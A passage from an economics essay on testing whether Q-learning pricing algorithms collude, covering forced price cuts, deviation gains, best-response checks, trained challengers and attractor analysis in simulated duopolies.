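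In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, because grim trigger punishes higher prices as well. The reply is correct as theory. With one round of memory, grim trigger means charging the high price only if both firms charged exactly that price in the last round, so a rival breaks the condition by charging either more or less. Punishing higher prices costs the firms nothing as long as nobody raises a price. Epivent and Lambin themselves accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium.

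The reply does not explain how the programs came to behave this way, and Calvano and colleagues call it puzzling. The programs have no understanding of strategy and learn only from the profits they earn, so it is unclear why they would learn to punish a move that benefits them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a more selective rule by hand, which charges the Nash price if the rival's last price was below a threshold and the high price otherwise, and so would ignore price rises. This rule fits into the same list of 225 states, but training did not produce it. This may be because each program's best price after a disturbance depends on what the other is about to charge. If the firm that raised its price charges a low price in the next round, its rival may do best by also charging a low price, and neither then learns to keep its price high.

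So price wars after price rises weaken the inference from "a price war followed the cut" to "the pair has a rule against undercutting", because much the same war follows a move that no firm needs to deter. They do not refute collusion. The results below the Nash price weaken the inference further, because there the same kind of response holds two firms at prices that are bad for both. Punishment of this kind could explain why a pair keeps its prices, but not why it settled on high ones.

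It also makes these pairs unlike most human cartels. In Harrington's example of two firms that match each other's price rises, one firm may have raised its price to invite the other to collude. If one of these programs raised its price, it would start a price war.

A tester should force a price rise as well as a price cut. A rival that responds only to cuts gives better evidence of deterrence than one that responds to both, although a rival that responds to both can still make undercutting unprofitable.

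### Cuts that last

A firm that discovered a profitable price cut would probably continue it for more than one round. This table shows how much the length of the deviation can matter in the two-price game. In each row, both firms follow the same rule, and the experimenter forces one of them to charge the low price for one round, five rounds or forever. The entries are deviation gains at δ = 0.95.

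| Rule that both firms follow | One round | Five rounds | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge high | +0.030 | +0.138 | +0.608 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.078 | −0.213 | −0.805 |
| Grim trigger | −2.147 | −2.147 | −2.147 |
| Grim trigger, but only after two cuts in a row | +0.030 | −2.009 | −2.009 |
| After a cut, low for one round, then high for five rounds whatever happens | −0.078 | about 0 | +0.088 |

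A one-round test would give the wrong result for the last two pairs. It would make firms that tolerate a single cut look as if they never punish, because it stops before triggering their response. Firms that punish once and then charge high prices for five rounds would look the same as firms playing win-stay, lose-shift, even though a firm could profit by continuing to undercut them.

A program with two prices and one round of memory could not follow either of these rules, since both require it to count rounds. But Calvano and colleagues point out in their working paper that a larger set of prices can substitute for a longer memory. A program with 15 prices can in effect keep count by charging a slightly different price at each stage of a punishment.

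The working paper also includes a five-round cut. The rival's response became a little harsher after the second round of undercutting and then levelled off, and prices began to recover as soon as the override ended. The published study reports a similar pattern. On average, rivals did not go back to high prices while the undercutting continued, unlike the exploitable firms in the table.

A longer cut can also distinguish between the following three rules, which all charge a low price in the round after the first cut. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners in a simple market learned win-stay, lose-shift. During a five-round cut, a firm using this rule would alternate between low and high prices, because it tries the high price again after a round in which both firms charge a low one. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran their threshold rule against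 a scripted rival that undercut for five rounds, the rule charged the Nash price for five rounds and then returned to the high price together with the rival. A hand-written grim trigger never returned to the high price.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) gives a further reason to use longer cuts when testing learned policies. Late in training, a program rarely explores, and it almost never explores twice in a row. If the chance of exploring is 1 per cent, the chance of exploring in two given successive rounds is 1 in 10,000. The program therefore compares its policy almost entirely with single-round deviations. A forced one-round cut repeats a deviation that the program has already tried many times, and the policy it kept after those trials is likely to pass. The program has tried longer deviations much less often, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculate that the best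 of them would raise an agent's profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

A permanent override also has the advantage that the deviator never regains control, so the deviation gain depends only on the rival's policy. But charging the same low price forever is a crude deviation, and a more varied one may still be profitable against a rival that punishes the constant low price.

### Price wars that end suddenly

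A one-round price cut can have lasting effects, and a tester who stops recording too early may get the sign of the deviation gain wrong. This can happen in Ye's market, where demand in each round is high or low with equal probability and both firms see which it is before they set their prices. Costs are zero, and the firms choose from 11 prices between 0 and 5. With δ at 0.96, about half of Ye's 1,000 pairs charged the same constant price in both demand states, 2.66 on average.

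When Ye forced a price cut in these pairs, prices fell, often to between 0.5 and 1.5, and stayed low for several rounds. They then reached what Ye calls a restart point, a pair of low prices after which both programs jumped almost straight back to the old price. These episodes lasted about 7.5 rounds on average, compared with 4.5 to 4.9 rounds when demand never changed. Ye plotted only episodes of equal length, because averaging across different lengths would have blurred the jump.

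When prices recover gradually, as they do on average in the original experiments, a tester can see that a price war is ending. Before a restart point there is no such sign, so a record that stops after five rounds would show steady low prices, just as it would under grim trigger or after a complete breakdown of cooperation.

The profit calculation can also go wrong if it covers too few rounds. In this market the cheaper firm sells 10 − p units when demand is high and 6 − p when it is low, and firms that charge the same price split the sales. Suppose both firms charge 3 and one undercuts to 2.5 while demand is high. The deviator earns 18.75 that round instead of 10.5, a gain of 8.25. If both firms then charge 1, it earns 3.5 per round on average instead of 7.5. After two rounds of low prices its discounted losses come to about 7.5, which is less than the gain, so the cut still looks profitable.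 After three rounds they come to 11.1, which is more than the gain. If the price war lasts six rounds, the deviation gain over the whole price war is −12.6.

Random demand also means that the same forced cut can play out in many ways. In one of Ye's pairs, an undercut from a price of 4 made money only if demand followed one of two sequences, which had a combined probability of 18.75 per cent. Ye therefore simulated each cut 1,000 times and compared average profits.

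The timing of the cut also matters. The smallest undercut was profitable in 17 per cent of cases when Ye forced it during low demand and in 31 per cent during high demand. A cut during high demand captures more sales immediately, but the price war that follows is spread over rounds of both high and low demand. A tester who forced cuts only during low demand would therefore overstate how well punishment deters them.

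It made almost no difference to Ye's averages which of the two agents deviated, although an individual pair can still be lopsided.

### What the deviator does next

The deviator's own later prices affect the deviation gain as much as its rival's do. In the 15-price duopoly, a firm that the experimenter has forced from 1.78 to 1.74 charges about 1.55 in the next round, before it has seen any response. In their working paper, Calvano and colleagues regarded this as better evidence of collusion than the rival's cut. They argued that a firm that only wanted to protect its market share would wait until it had seen the rival's lower price, so a deviator that cuts at once must be responding to its own deviation and taking part in the punishment. But a short-sighted firm that expected its rival to stay at 1.78 would also cut at once, to about 1.60, so only the further drop from about 1.60 to 1.55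 needs another explanation.

Courthoud shows that a deviator's own policy can produce the entire loss that follows a deviation. Two Q-learners competed in a market with only five prices and much closer substitutes, and each saw only its own last price. Across 100 simulations, they still ended up closer to monopoly prices than to Nash prices. When Courthoud forced one of them to its static best response, the other couldn't see the change and kept its own price the same. In what Courthoud calls self-punishment, the deviator then cut its price even further, earned less than usual for a couple of rounds, and returned to the high price.

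The high price persists because a Q-learner judges a price cut partly by its estimates for the next round. Those estimates are low because its own policy after a cut is to charge an even lower price, so it treats the cut as a mistake. The estimates are wrong, because the rival cannot see the cut and will charge the high price again. The Q-learner could therefore undercut in every round and earn more each time, but it would have to explore at least twice in a row to discover this.

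Harrington suggested that, in a market as simple as this one, the law could prohibit algorithms that base their prices on a rival's past prices. Courthoud's agents would comply with that rule and still charge high prices. Those high prices are spurious collusion, although Courthoud argues that the agents meet Harrington's definition of collusion. That definition requires a link between one firm's price and its rivals' later prices, and there is none here.

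To separate a self-inflicted loss from punishment by the rival, a tester can calculate what the deviator would have earned if it had gone straight back to its old price while the rival charged the prices recorded in the disturbed run. The deviation gain then has three parts:

G = g + A + B

Here g is the extra profit in the forced round. A is the later change in discounted profit that the rival's recorded prices would have caused if the deviator had held its old price. B is the further change due to the deviator's own later prices. If the rival never responds, A is zero.

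For two win-stay, lose-shift firms in the two-price game, g is +0.030. In the next round the rival charges the low price. If the deviator had returned to the high price, it would have earned S = 0.1180 instead of R = 0.3375, so A is −0.95 × 0.2195, or −0.209. The deviator actually charges the low price too and earns P = 0.2229, so B is +0.100. The three parts sum to −0.078. The rival's response accounts for all of the loss, and the deviator's own low price reduces it.

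The first round after a cut in the 15-price duopoly is similar. With its rival charging 1.54, a deviator that went back to 1.78 would earn about 0.125 less than usual. Charging 1.55 instead reduces that loss by about 0.054. At least in that round, the deviator's low price limits its losses from the price war, though it may also prolong the war.

A self-punishing agent has the opposite pattern. Suppose two firms with a unit cost of 1 both charge 1.80 and share 100 customers, so that each earns 40. The experimenter forces one firm to cut its price to 1.70, and it wins every customer and earns 70. Following its own policy, it then charges 1.20 for two rounds, earning 20 in each, and returns to 1.80. The rival stays at 1.80 throughout. With δ = 0.95, g is +30, A is 0 and B is −37, so the deviator loses 7 overall even though the rival never punishes it.

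From the second round after the cut, the rival's recorded prices may be responses to the deviator's later prices as well as to the forced one. A tester can avoid this by running the pair again and holding the deviator at its old price after the cut while the rival responds. But this can create a price war that would not otherwise have happened. A win-stay, lose-shift firm returns to the high price only after a round in which both firms charged the same price. If the tester holds its partner at the high price, the two prices never match, so the firm charges the low price forever and the deviation gain falls from −0.078 to −4.14. With Courthoud's agents, the two methods give the same result because the rival's price does not depend on the deviator's.

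## Checking whether a better deviation would pay

Two frozen programs hold a high price in equilibrium only if neither could earn more by using any other policy against the other. A forced cut compares a program's policy with one alternative, which charges a different price for one round and then returns to the old policy. In the 15-price duopoly, each program could switch to 14 other prices in each of 225 states, which gives 3,150 single-round deviations per program and far more that last longer.

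### Why the check has to cover every state

The one-shot deviation principle makes this a finite check. If an agent cannot gain in any state by changing its price for one round and then returning to its policy, it cannot gain from a deviation of any length. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the result to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions taken in sequence. The result also applies to games because, once the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a one-person decision problem.

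Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, proves the principle by trimming a profitable deviation. Suppose some long deviation earns an extra ε. Because profits are bounded and the future is discounted, everything after some distant round is worth less than half of ε, so a plan that returns to the old policy at that point is still profitable. Now take the last round in which this shorter plan departs from the old policy. Either that departure is profitable in the state where it happens, or the agent can drop it without reducing its profit. If the agent keeps dropping departures from the end, it must eventually find a profitable one, since otherwise the plan would shrink back to the old policy without getting any worse. But the agent may reach that departure's state only after an earlier departure, so checking only on-path states can miss it.

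An exercise in Ali's notes shows how. Ann and Bob each work or shirk. Both earn 3 if both work and 1 if both shirk; someone who shirks alone earns 4 and leaves the other with −1. Both play tit-for-tat, which means that they start by working and then copy the other's last move. With δ = 0.3, Ann's options come out as follows:

| Ann's plan | Her payoffs | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 4.29 |
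| Shirk once, then play tit-for-tat | 4, −1, 4, −1, … | 4.07 |
| Shirk for ever | 4, 1, 1, 1, … | 4.43 |

Normal play reaches only the state in which both have just worked, and a one-round test there would show Ann losing 0.22 by shirking. Yet she gains 0.14 by shirking forever. A one-round deviation pays in the next state, where Ann has just shirked alone. Tit-for-tat has her work while Bob retaliates, which is worth 0.22 to her from that round on, whereas shirking again is worth 1.43. The same happens at any δ between 1/4 and 1/3.

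The full check can also fail a pair in which neither agent would gain by leaving normal play. At δ = 0.5, neither agent gains by shirking, whether once or forever, so tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium. But after Ann has shirked alone, Bob would earn 6 by forgiving her and only 4.67 by retaliating as tit-for-tat prescribes, so his threat deters her even though it isn't credible. Checking single-round deviations in every state therefore tests for subgame perfection, which is a stricter condition than the auditor needs. To find out whether an agent would gain by leaving normal play, the auditor has to compute the value of the best policy starting from the on-path state.

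### A pair that passes on one side only

Den Boer and colleagues write the strategies of firms A and B, the lopsided pair in the two-price game, as four letters. C ("comply") is the high price and D ("defect") is the low one. The four letters give the firm's next price after CC, CD, DC and DD, in that order, where the first letter of each pair is the firm's own last price and the second is its rival's. Win-stay, lose-shift is CDDC, grim trigger is CDDD, and a firm that always charges the low price plays DDDD.

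Firm A plays CCDC and firm B plays CDCC. Since each firm puts its own price first, a round in which only A cut is DC for A and CD for B. Written out from A's side, the two strategies fit together like this:

| Last round (A, B) | A's next price | B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | C |
| C, D | C | C |
| D, C | D | D |
| D, D | C | C |

If the experimenter forces A to charge D, the third row applies and then the fourth, which reproduces the win-stay, lose-shift trace. A has no better policy, because whenever A alone cuts its price, B responds in the next round, and the resulting round of low profits costs A more than it gains from the cut.

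If the experimenter forces B to deviate instead, the second row applies for as long as B undercuts. B would earn 9 per cent more in every round by charging D for ever, a gain of 0.608 in discounted profit at δ = 0.95.

In the two-price game at δ = 0.95, forcing each agent in turn to cut its price is enough to show whether leaving the high price would be profitable. If a firm responds to a lone cut, its rival earns at most 0.2229 in the next round, so no series of such cuts can earn more than keeping the high price. If the firm ignores the cut, it will also ignore the next one, and its rival can undercut it indefinitely.

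With more prices this no longer holds. Suppose that both firms in the 15-price duopoly charge 1.78, and that firm 2's list includes these three entries:

- After 1.78 against firm 1's 1.58, charge 1.54.
- After 1.54 against firm 1's 1.54, charge 1.93.
- After 1.93 against firm 1's 1.66, charge 1.93 again.

The experimenter forces firm 1 to cut its price to 1.58. In the next round, firm 2 responds with 1.54 while firm 1, following its policy again, charges 1.58. Both then return to 1.78. The deviation gain is −0.040, so this deviation is unprofitable. But if firm 1 had charged 1.54 in the second round, firm 2 would have raised its price to 1.93 and kept it there, while firm 1 undercut it at 1.66 in every later round. By the demand formula, that plan raises firm 1's discounted profit by about 25 per cent. If firm 1's policy has a similar weakness, both firms pass the basic test even though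 either could exploit the other.

### Counting equilibria in the two-price game

There are only 256 pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could find every equilibrium by computer. At δ = 0.95 and with exploration switched off, there are three equilibria: both firms play win-stay-lose-shift, both play grim trigger, or both always charge the low price. About 43 per cent of the trained pairs reached one of the two equilibria that punish price cuts, and about 53 per cent reached none of the three.

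Their definition requires each strategy to be a best response in all four states, including those that normal play never reaches. In 16 of the 64 pairs that can charge the high price for ever, both firms respond to a lone price cut, and neither would profit by leaving the high price. Only two of these 16, the win-stay, lose-shift pair and the grim-trigger pair, are equilibria in every state. The other 14 fall into the residual group with the 48 pairs in which at least one firm could undercut its rival for ever. Den Boer and colleagues don't report how the trained pairs divide between these two kinds, so the 53 per cent overstates, by an unknown amount, how many were open to exploitation from normal play.

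Their account of training explains why so many pairs don't learn to keep prices high. While programs still pick many prices at random, punishing a price cut is pointless because most cuts are random. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the chance of a random price falls below 29 per cent, at about round 12,300 in their main setting. By then most programs have learned to charge the low price. A pair can learn that mutual high prices are worth keeping only if both programs pick the high price at random in the same round, usually several times. The chance that both do so in any one round is 2 per cent at round 12,300 and less than 0.01 per cent by round 40,000.

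Making exploration fade more slowly helps, but only to a limited extent. When den Boer and colleagues made it fade a hundred times more slowly, 55 per cent of pairs reached one of the two punishing equilibria, compared with 1 per cent when it faded a hundred times faster.

### Solving for the best response

Listing every pair of strategies is impossible in practice for larger games. With three prices there are 387 million pairs, and with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits. Testing one trained pair is much easier, because each program's policy is a known list.

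Call firm 2's list f, so that f(s) is the price it charges in state s. If firm 1 charges a in that state, it earns π(a, f(s)) and the next state is the price pair (a, f(s)). The most that firm 1 can earn from s onwards is then

V(s) = the largest value, over all 15 prices a, of π(a, f(s)) + δV(a, f(s)).

There is one such equation for each of the 225 states. To solve them, the tester starts with V = 0 everywhere, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new V, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most δ, so at δ = 0.95 about 270 passes cut it to a millionth of its starting value. That takes under a million evaluations, which an ordinary laptop does in moments.

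The tester then computes W(s), the discounted profit that firm 1's actual policy earns against f from the same state. The pair is in a Nash equilibrium if V equals W at the usual prices for both firms. If V exceeds W there for firm 1, it could earn more by pricing differently. Firm 2 follows its list throughout, so V already includes any punishment firm 2 has learned, and the prices that achieve V show how firm 1 can avoid it.

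For firm B in the two-price game, W is 6.75 and V is 7.36, a gap of 9 per cent. For firm A the gap is zero.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran this check on both agents in each of their 1,024 pairs. The average gain from switching to a best response was 17.5 per cent, the median was 16.2 per cent and the maximum was 93.7 per cent. Of the 2,048 agents, 124 were already playing a best response, but both agents were doing so in only one pair. Yet the one-round cut had lost money in 92 per cent of the 1,024 pairs. In the five pairs that they trained to the original stopping rule, the average gain was smaller, at 10.4 per cent.

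The count of exact best responses is a harsh measure on its own. As Calvano and colleagues point out, a program often misses the best response only because the ideal price lies between two prices on the grid and it has picked the wrong one. Such a program fails the check narrowly, but an average gap of 10 or 17 per cent is too large to be due to rounding.

### Why an earlier check found a loss of 0.2 per cent

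Calvano and colleagues had also compared their programs with a best response, and their result looks very different. They call the profit a program forgoes its Q-loss. In their main setting it averaged 0.2 per cent on path and 1.8 per cent over all states, and about half of the pairs were in a Nash equilibrium. That share was 67 per cent among pairs with constant prices and 2.5 per cent among pairs with cycles of three or more rounds. The equilibrium pairs had almost the same average profit index as the full sample, 0.85, so high prices did not depend on mistakes. Calvano and colleagues concluded that there was "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms", however clever the opponent.

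Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose a way to reconcile the two results. As they read the 2020 procedure, the Q-loss measures what an agent could gain by changing its price once and then returning to its policy. Their own figure measures what it could gain by changing its whole policy. For Firm B, cutting its price once is worth 0.0304, or 0.45 per cent of its discounted profit, while cutting it for ever is worth 9 per cent, exactly 20 times as much.

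The gain from a better policy equals the discounted sum of the single-round gains along the path that the new policy takes. If Ann shirks for ever, she loses 0.22 at the first step and gains 1.21 one round later, so her total gain is −0.22 + 0.3 × 1.21, or about 0.14. The on-path Q-loss measures only the first step of such a plan. The later steps are off path, where Calvano and colleagues found a larger average loss. A policy with a single-round gain of 1.8 per cent in every round would gain roughly 36 per cent in total at δ = 0.95, so a full gap of 17.5 per cent is compatible with their numbers.

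This reading of the procedure is less certain. Calvano and colleagues write that they determined each program's best response to its rival, which sounds like the exact check, but they also write that they solved a system of linear equations. The equations for V are not linear, because each one picks the largest of 15 values. They become linear only if you fix what the agent will do from the next round on. The mention of linear equations therefore supports Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

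If they are right, both figures can be correct, but the 2020 paper uses the term "Nash equilibrium" too loosely, because a pair can have no profitable one-round deviation on path and still not be a Nash equilibrium, as the example of Ann and Bob shows. If they are wrong, the two studies contradict each other, since finding half of all pairs in equilibrium is hard to reconcile with finding one in 1,024, and training length seems to explain only part of the difference. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) have published their data and code, so anyone could find out by running both calculations on the same policies.

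### Rivals that are not perfect optimisers

No real competitor would have firm 2's complete list and solve 225 equations against it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that no learning program does this either, and say they use the exact best response to measure the size of the gap. One could still object that a cartel needs to deter only its actual rivals. If every price cut a rival is likely to try loses money, high prices will last even if a perfect optimiser could find a profitable cut.

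The objection holds against some conclusions. A gap of 17.5 per cent does not show that high prices will soon collapse, because someone has to find the better policy first. Finding it in a live market could also cost a firm more than the policy would earn. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that at δ = 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds make up less than 0.1 per cent of a firm's discounted total, and a Q-learner needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn a new policy. But the high prices take just as long to emerge, and Den Boer and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue that the firms' gains from collusion are negligible. Anyone who studies where two programs end up without counting the cost of learning should leave that cost out for a challenger too.

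An ordinary Q-learner can also find a better policy, even though it isn't a perfect optimiser. Courthoud restarted the training of one program in the 2020 market while keeping its partner, a Q-learner of the same kind, frozen. The restarted program learned to earn more than before. The high price had lasted because both programs stopped exploring at the same time, so neither had trained against a rival whose policy had stopped changing.

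Unlike a frozen partner, a real one might keep learning and change its prices once the challenger began to exploit it, so Courthoud's result doesn't show that the extra profit would last.

Carissimo (2025) applies the best-response test to the choice of algorithm rather than to prices, asking whether each firm's algorithm, with its settings, is a best response to the other firm's. Carissimo finds that collusion thrives only when firms set up their algorithms together to raise joint profit, and that algorithms set up competitively end up pricing close to the competitive level. A manager is far more likely to try out different learning rates than to solve for V, and by this account even that much optimisation removes most of the collusion. The two checks can disagree, because a pair of frozen policies might be in equilibrium even though either firm would have earned more by choosing a different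 algorithm before training began.

How much the gap matters depends on the claim being tested. The exact check refutes the claim that neither agent could gain by deviating, regardless of who could find the better policy. It doesn't settle the weaker claim that punishment deters the deviations a given type of rival would find. To support that claim, a tester has to specify the type of rival and let it search for a profitable deviation.

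### Training a challenger

When agents' policies are neural networks or their states include long histories, the tester can't list every state and has to approximate the best response. The tester usually freezes the partner and trains a new agent, the challenger, against it. Because the partner no longer changes, the challenger faces a stable single-agent learning problem, the setting reinforcement learning was designed for. After training, the tester freezes the challenger too, starts it from the pair's usual prices, and compares its discounted profit with that of the agent it replaced. The comparison excludes the challenger's losses during training because it measures what the finished policy would earn.

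In Courthoud's version, the challenger is one of the original two programs. Its chance of exploring resets to 100 per cent and falls again on the original schedule, and training ends under the original convergence rule. Courthoud tried three kinds of partner. The challenger earned more against a partner from the standard 2020 market and against one that saw only its own past prices. Against a partner that always charged the Nash price, it found nothing better than the competitive price.

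Courthoud presents the procedure as a test for collusion, arguing that only collusive policies can be exploited. This works when the collusion leaves some deviations profitable. But a challenger would gain nothing against a frozen grim-trigger firm, so the test would group that firm with the Nash pricer, even though it enforces high prices perfectly. A tester can tell the two apart by also checking the price. If the challenger cannot profit and the price is high, enforcement is a serious possibility, since there is nothing to enforce at the Nash price. It would have been useful to add a scripted grim-trigger partner to Courthoud's three, to show how a challenger fails against real enforcement.

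A challenger's gain is a lower bound on the gain from the best response, because the best response does at least as well as any policy the challenger could find. If the challenger gains 6 per cent, a deviation worth at least 6 per cent exists. Finding no gain is only weak evidence that no profitable deviation exists, because the challenger may have explored too little, stopped too early, or settled on a policy that it could improve only by changing several prices at once.

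The 25 per cent plan against firm 2 shows how easily that can happen. Starting from 1.78, the challenger has to charge 1.58, 1.54 and 1.66 in three successive rounds before it gets any of the reward, and it loses money over the first two rounds combined. If it explores in one round out of ten and picks among 15 prices, it will make those three choices by chance about once in 3.4 million attempts.

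In Courthoud's standard market, full retraining found a better policy, but a weaker challenger missed the gain. This second version of the test needs no new training in the market. Courthoud estimated profits and the partner's reactions from one program's past records, using the most recent observation for each state and price, and computed the best policy those records implied. (Regret audits of agents in use also start from a firm's own records.) The resulting policy charged more competitive prices but did not earn significantly more, and Courthoud suspects that it fitted noise in the data. Anyone who had run only this version would have wrongly concluded that the partner left nothing to exploit.

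A challenger's failure to find a better deviation is more informative if the tester has given it every advantage. The challenger can begin training as a copy of the agent it replaces, so that it only has to find an improvement. Some of its training games can start from unusual prices, so that it practises in states it would seldom reach by itself. The tester should train several challengers with different learning methods and report the largest gain among them. It also helps to run the same challengers on a small tabular market where the exact answer is known. If they recover most of the available gain there, their failure against a larger agent is stronger evidence that no better deviation exists, though it doesn't put an upper limit on what a better challenger might gain.

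## Telling punishment from a mechanical return

After a forced price cut in the 15-price duopoly, prices usually fall for a few rounds and then return to their earlier level. This pattern may reflect punishment followed by forgiveness, or the two frozen policies may return to the same prices after any disturbance because they have no others to settle at. Agents can even reach high prices without any punishment, through errors in how they learn.

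### Where two frozen policies end up

When two policies with one round of memory are frozen, each of the 225 states always leads to the same next state, so play must end in an attractor, which is either a constant pair of prices or a cycle. An attractor's basin is the set of states that lead to it. If the two policies have several attractors, play returns to the original one after a forced deviation only if the deviation leads to a state in that attractor's basin.

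Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced all 225 states for each of their 1,024 trained pairs. In 914 pairs, or 89 per cent, every state led to the same attractor. These pairs would return to their usual prices after any disturbance, including a price rise or a random change to both prices.

Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 2020. In 92 per cent of their pairs, play reached the usual prices from every state, and in 98 per cent, fewer than three states led anywhere else. In one pair they mapped in full, play took six rounds on average to reach the usual prices and 18 at most. It first moved towards low prices and then climbed. They concluded that the programs had learned to resume cooperation after any deviation, whether by one firm or both, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the return has little to do with deviations.

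Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested how much of the return comes from training. They filled 1,024 pairs of Q-tables with random numbers, so each frozen policy was a random list of prices. They then ran the same forced-deviation test on these pairs, with five trials per pair.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair, on average | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
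| Trials that returned to the old prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Rounds needed to return, on average | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that ended at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

The random pairs behave much as probability theory predicts. A random map on 225 states has about 3.4 attractors on average, and two states picked at random lead to the same attractor about two times in three. Only about 8 per cent of such maps have a single attractor, compared with 89 per cent of trained pairs, so training clearly makes a single attractor more likely.

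The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because two programs that have learned nothing can settle at fairly high prices and return to them after a cut. The 15 prices are spread evenly around the midpoint between the Nash and monopoly prices, so a random list of prices has an average price index of about 0.5.

### What a return is worth as evidence

Since trained pairs return in 99.2 per cent of trials and random pairs in 70.4 per cent, one return raises the odds that a pair is trained by a factor of only 1.4. It is even weaker evidence of punishment, because a pair may return without punishing or punish without returning. All four combinations occur in the two-price game:

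| Rules | Attractors | Returns after a cut | Punishes the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms always charge high | 1 | Yes | No |
| Both play win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Both play grim trigger | 2 | No | Yes |
| The deviator repeats its own last price; its rival always charges high | 2 | No | No |

Two firms that both play win-stay, lose-shift return to the high price within two rounds from any state. The single round of low prices after a price cut still makes the cut unprofitable, and the two strategies are in equilibrium even in states reached only by deviating. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives conditions under which Q-learners move from always charging the low price to win-stay, lose-shift, although the proof applies only to self-play.

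A single attractor therefore doesn't rule out punishment, or even make it much less likely. In the two-price game, 64 pairs of rules can charge the high price forever. Both firms punish a lone cut in 16 of these pairs. Three of those 16 (19 per cent) reach the high price from every state, compared with 13 of the other 48 (27 per cent).

With a single attractor, play after a price cut and play after a price rise must end at the same point, but the prices along the way can differ, contrary to what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue. The deviation gain depends on those prices. For example, firms that always charge high and firms that play win-stay, lose-shift have the same attractor and the same basin, but a one-round cut gains 0.030 against firms that always charge high and loses 0.078 against firms that play win-stay, lose-shift.

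The rival's prices before the return to the usual price are better evidence. Suppose the usual price is 1.78, the tenth of the 15 prices. A rival with a random list would lower its price after a disturbance 60 per cent of the time and would charge 1.70 on average. The trained rivals lowered their prices in 99 per cent of pairs, to about the Nash price on average. So training must have lowered the off-path prices, whether or not it taught the programs to punish.

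Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also looked for a pattern in those off-path prices by comparing each program's responses to every possible rival price with the static best responses. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of responses rise in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated, averaged only 0.18. They take this as evidence that the policies have no best-response logic to support a threat.

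But a perfect punisher would also score low. Grim trigger sets the same low price after every rival price except the agreed one. If the agreed price is the tenth of 15, the rank correlation between grim trigger's responses and a rising curve is only about 0.12. The range of scores is more informative. The learned policies scored from −0.70 to 0.84, whereas grim trigger would score from about −0.1 to 0.4 across the agreed prices usual in these experiments. The programs therefore do not all follow one such rule, although some may punish in their own ways.

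### Overshooting after small cuts

Calvano and colleagues regard overshooting as a sign of punishment, as when a forced price cut from 1.78 to 1.74 is followed by a drop to about 1.55. Overshooting rules out a smooth return, but frozen policies can overshoot without having any rule for punishing.

A rival with a random list of prices would charge less than 1.74 in the next round 53 per cent of the time, so overshooting alone is weak evidence of punishment. The fall to 1.55 is harder to explain by chance, since a random list would give an average price of 1.70.

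The low prices may be left over from early training, when both programs still picked most prices at random. Against a rival that picks all 15 prices equally often, 1.58 is the most profitable price under the demand formula. A program could learn prices near 1.58 for most states and later change its prices only in the states it kept visiting. This would explain why, in the 2020 experiments, rivals ended up pricing between 1.5 and 1.6 almost regardless of the size of the cut or the usual price. This explanation fits less well with the average of about 1.47 that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found after cuts to the static best response.

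Their own explanation is similar. As exploration fades, the programs mostly play around their usual prices and get little further experience elsewhere. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the off-path policy effectively untrained. That description is too strong for the 2020 experiments, where random exploration alone updated each cell about 20 times, reducing the weight on its starting value to only 3 per cent. But the programs gained much of that experience while their rival was still behaving randomly.

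Lopes de Moraes and De Losso support their explanation by dividing the same price range more finely while keeping the amount of training fixed. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. We would expect this fall if coordination depends on experience near the usual path. But learned punishment should also weaken, because the programs would have to learn it in many more states.

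Low prices left over from early training could still deter a price cut. If the rival charges less than a non-punishing firm would and the deviator loses money, the response counts as enforcement whatever its origin. An origin in early training weakens only the claim that the programs learned to punish *because* punishment keeps prices high.

A tester could check how much the arrangement of off-path prices matters by shuffling them. The tester would keep each program's response to the usual prices and randomly reassign its other 224 prices among the remaining states. If a shallow cut still produced a fall as deep as before the shuffle, generally low off-path prices would be enough to explain the overshooting.

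### High prices through learning errors

In the simplest form of spurious collusion, a program misjudges a price because it tried that price at a bad time. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, compare asynchronous learning, in which a program learns only about the price it charged, with synchronous learning, in which it also calculates what other prices would have earned. When the programs give no weight to future profit, synchronous learning leads to competitive prices, but asynchronous learning can lead to prices close to the monopoly level.

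High starting estimates, known as optimistic initialisation, can cause this. The program overestimates the profit from every untried price, so it tries one, earns less than the estimate, and moves on to another. Consider two firms, A and B, with a unit cost of 1 and possible prices of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. The cheaper firm serves the whole market of one unit, and firms with equal prices share it. Neither firm gives any weight to future profit, and each replaces its estimate for a price with the latest profit that price earned. All estimates start at 1, which is more than any price can earn.

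| Round | A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

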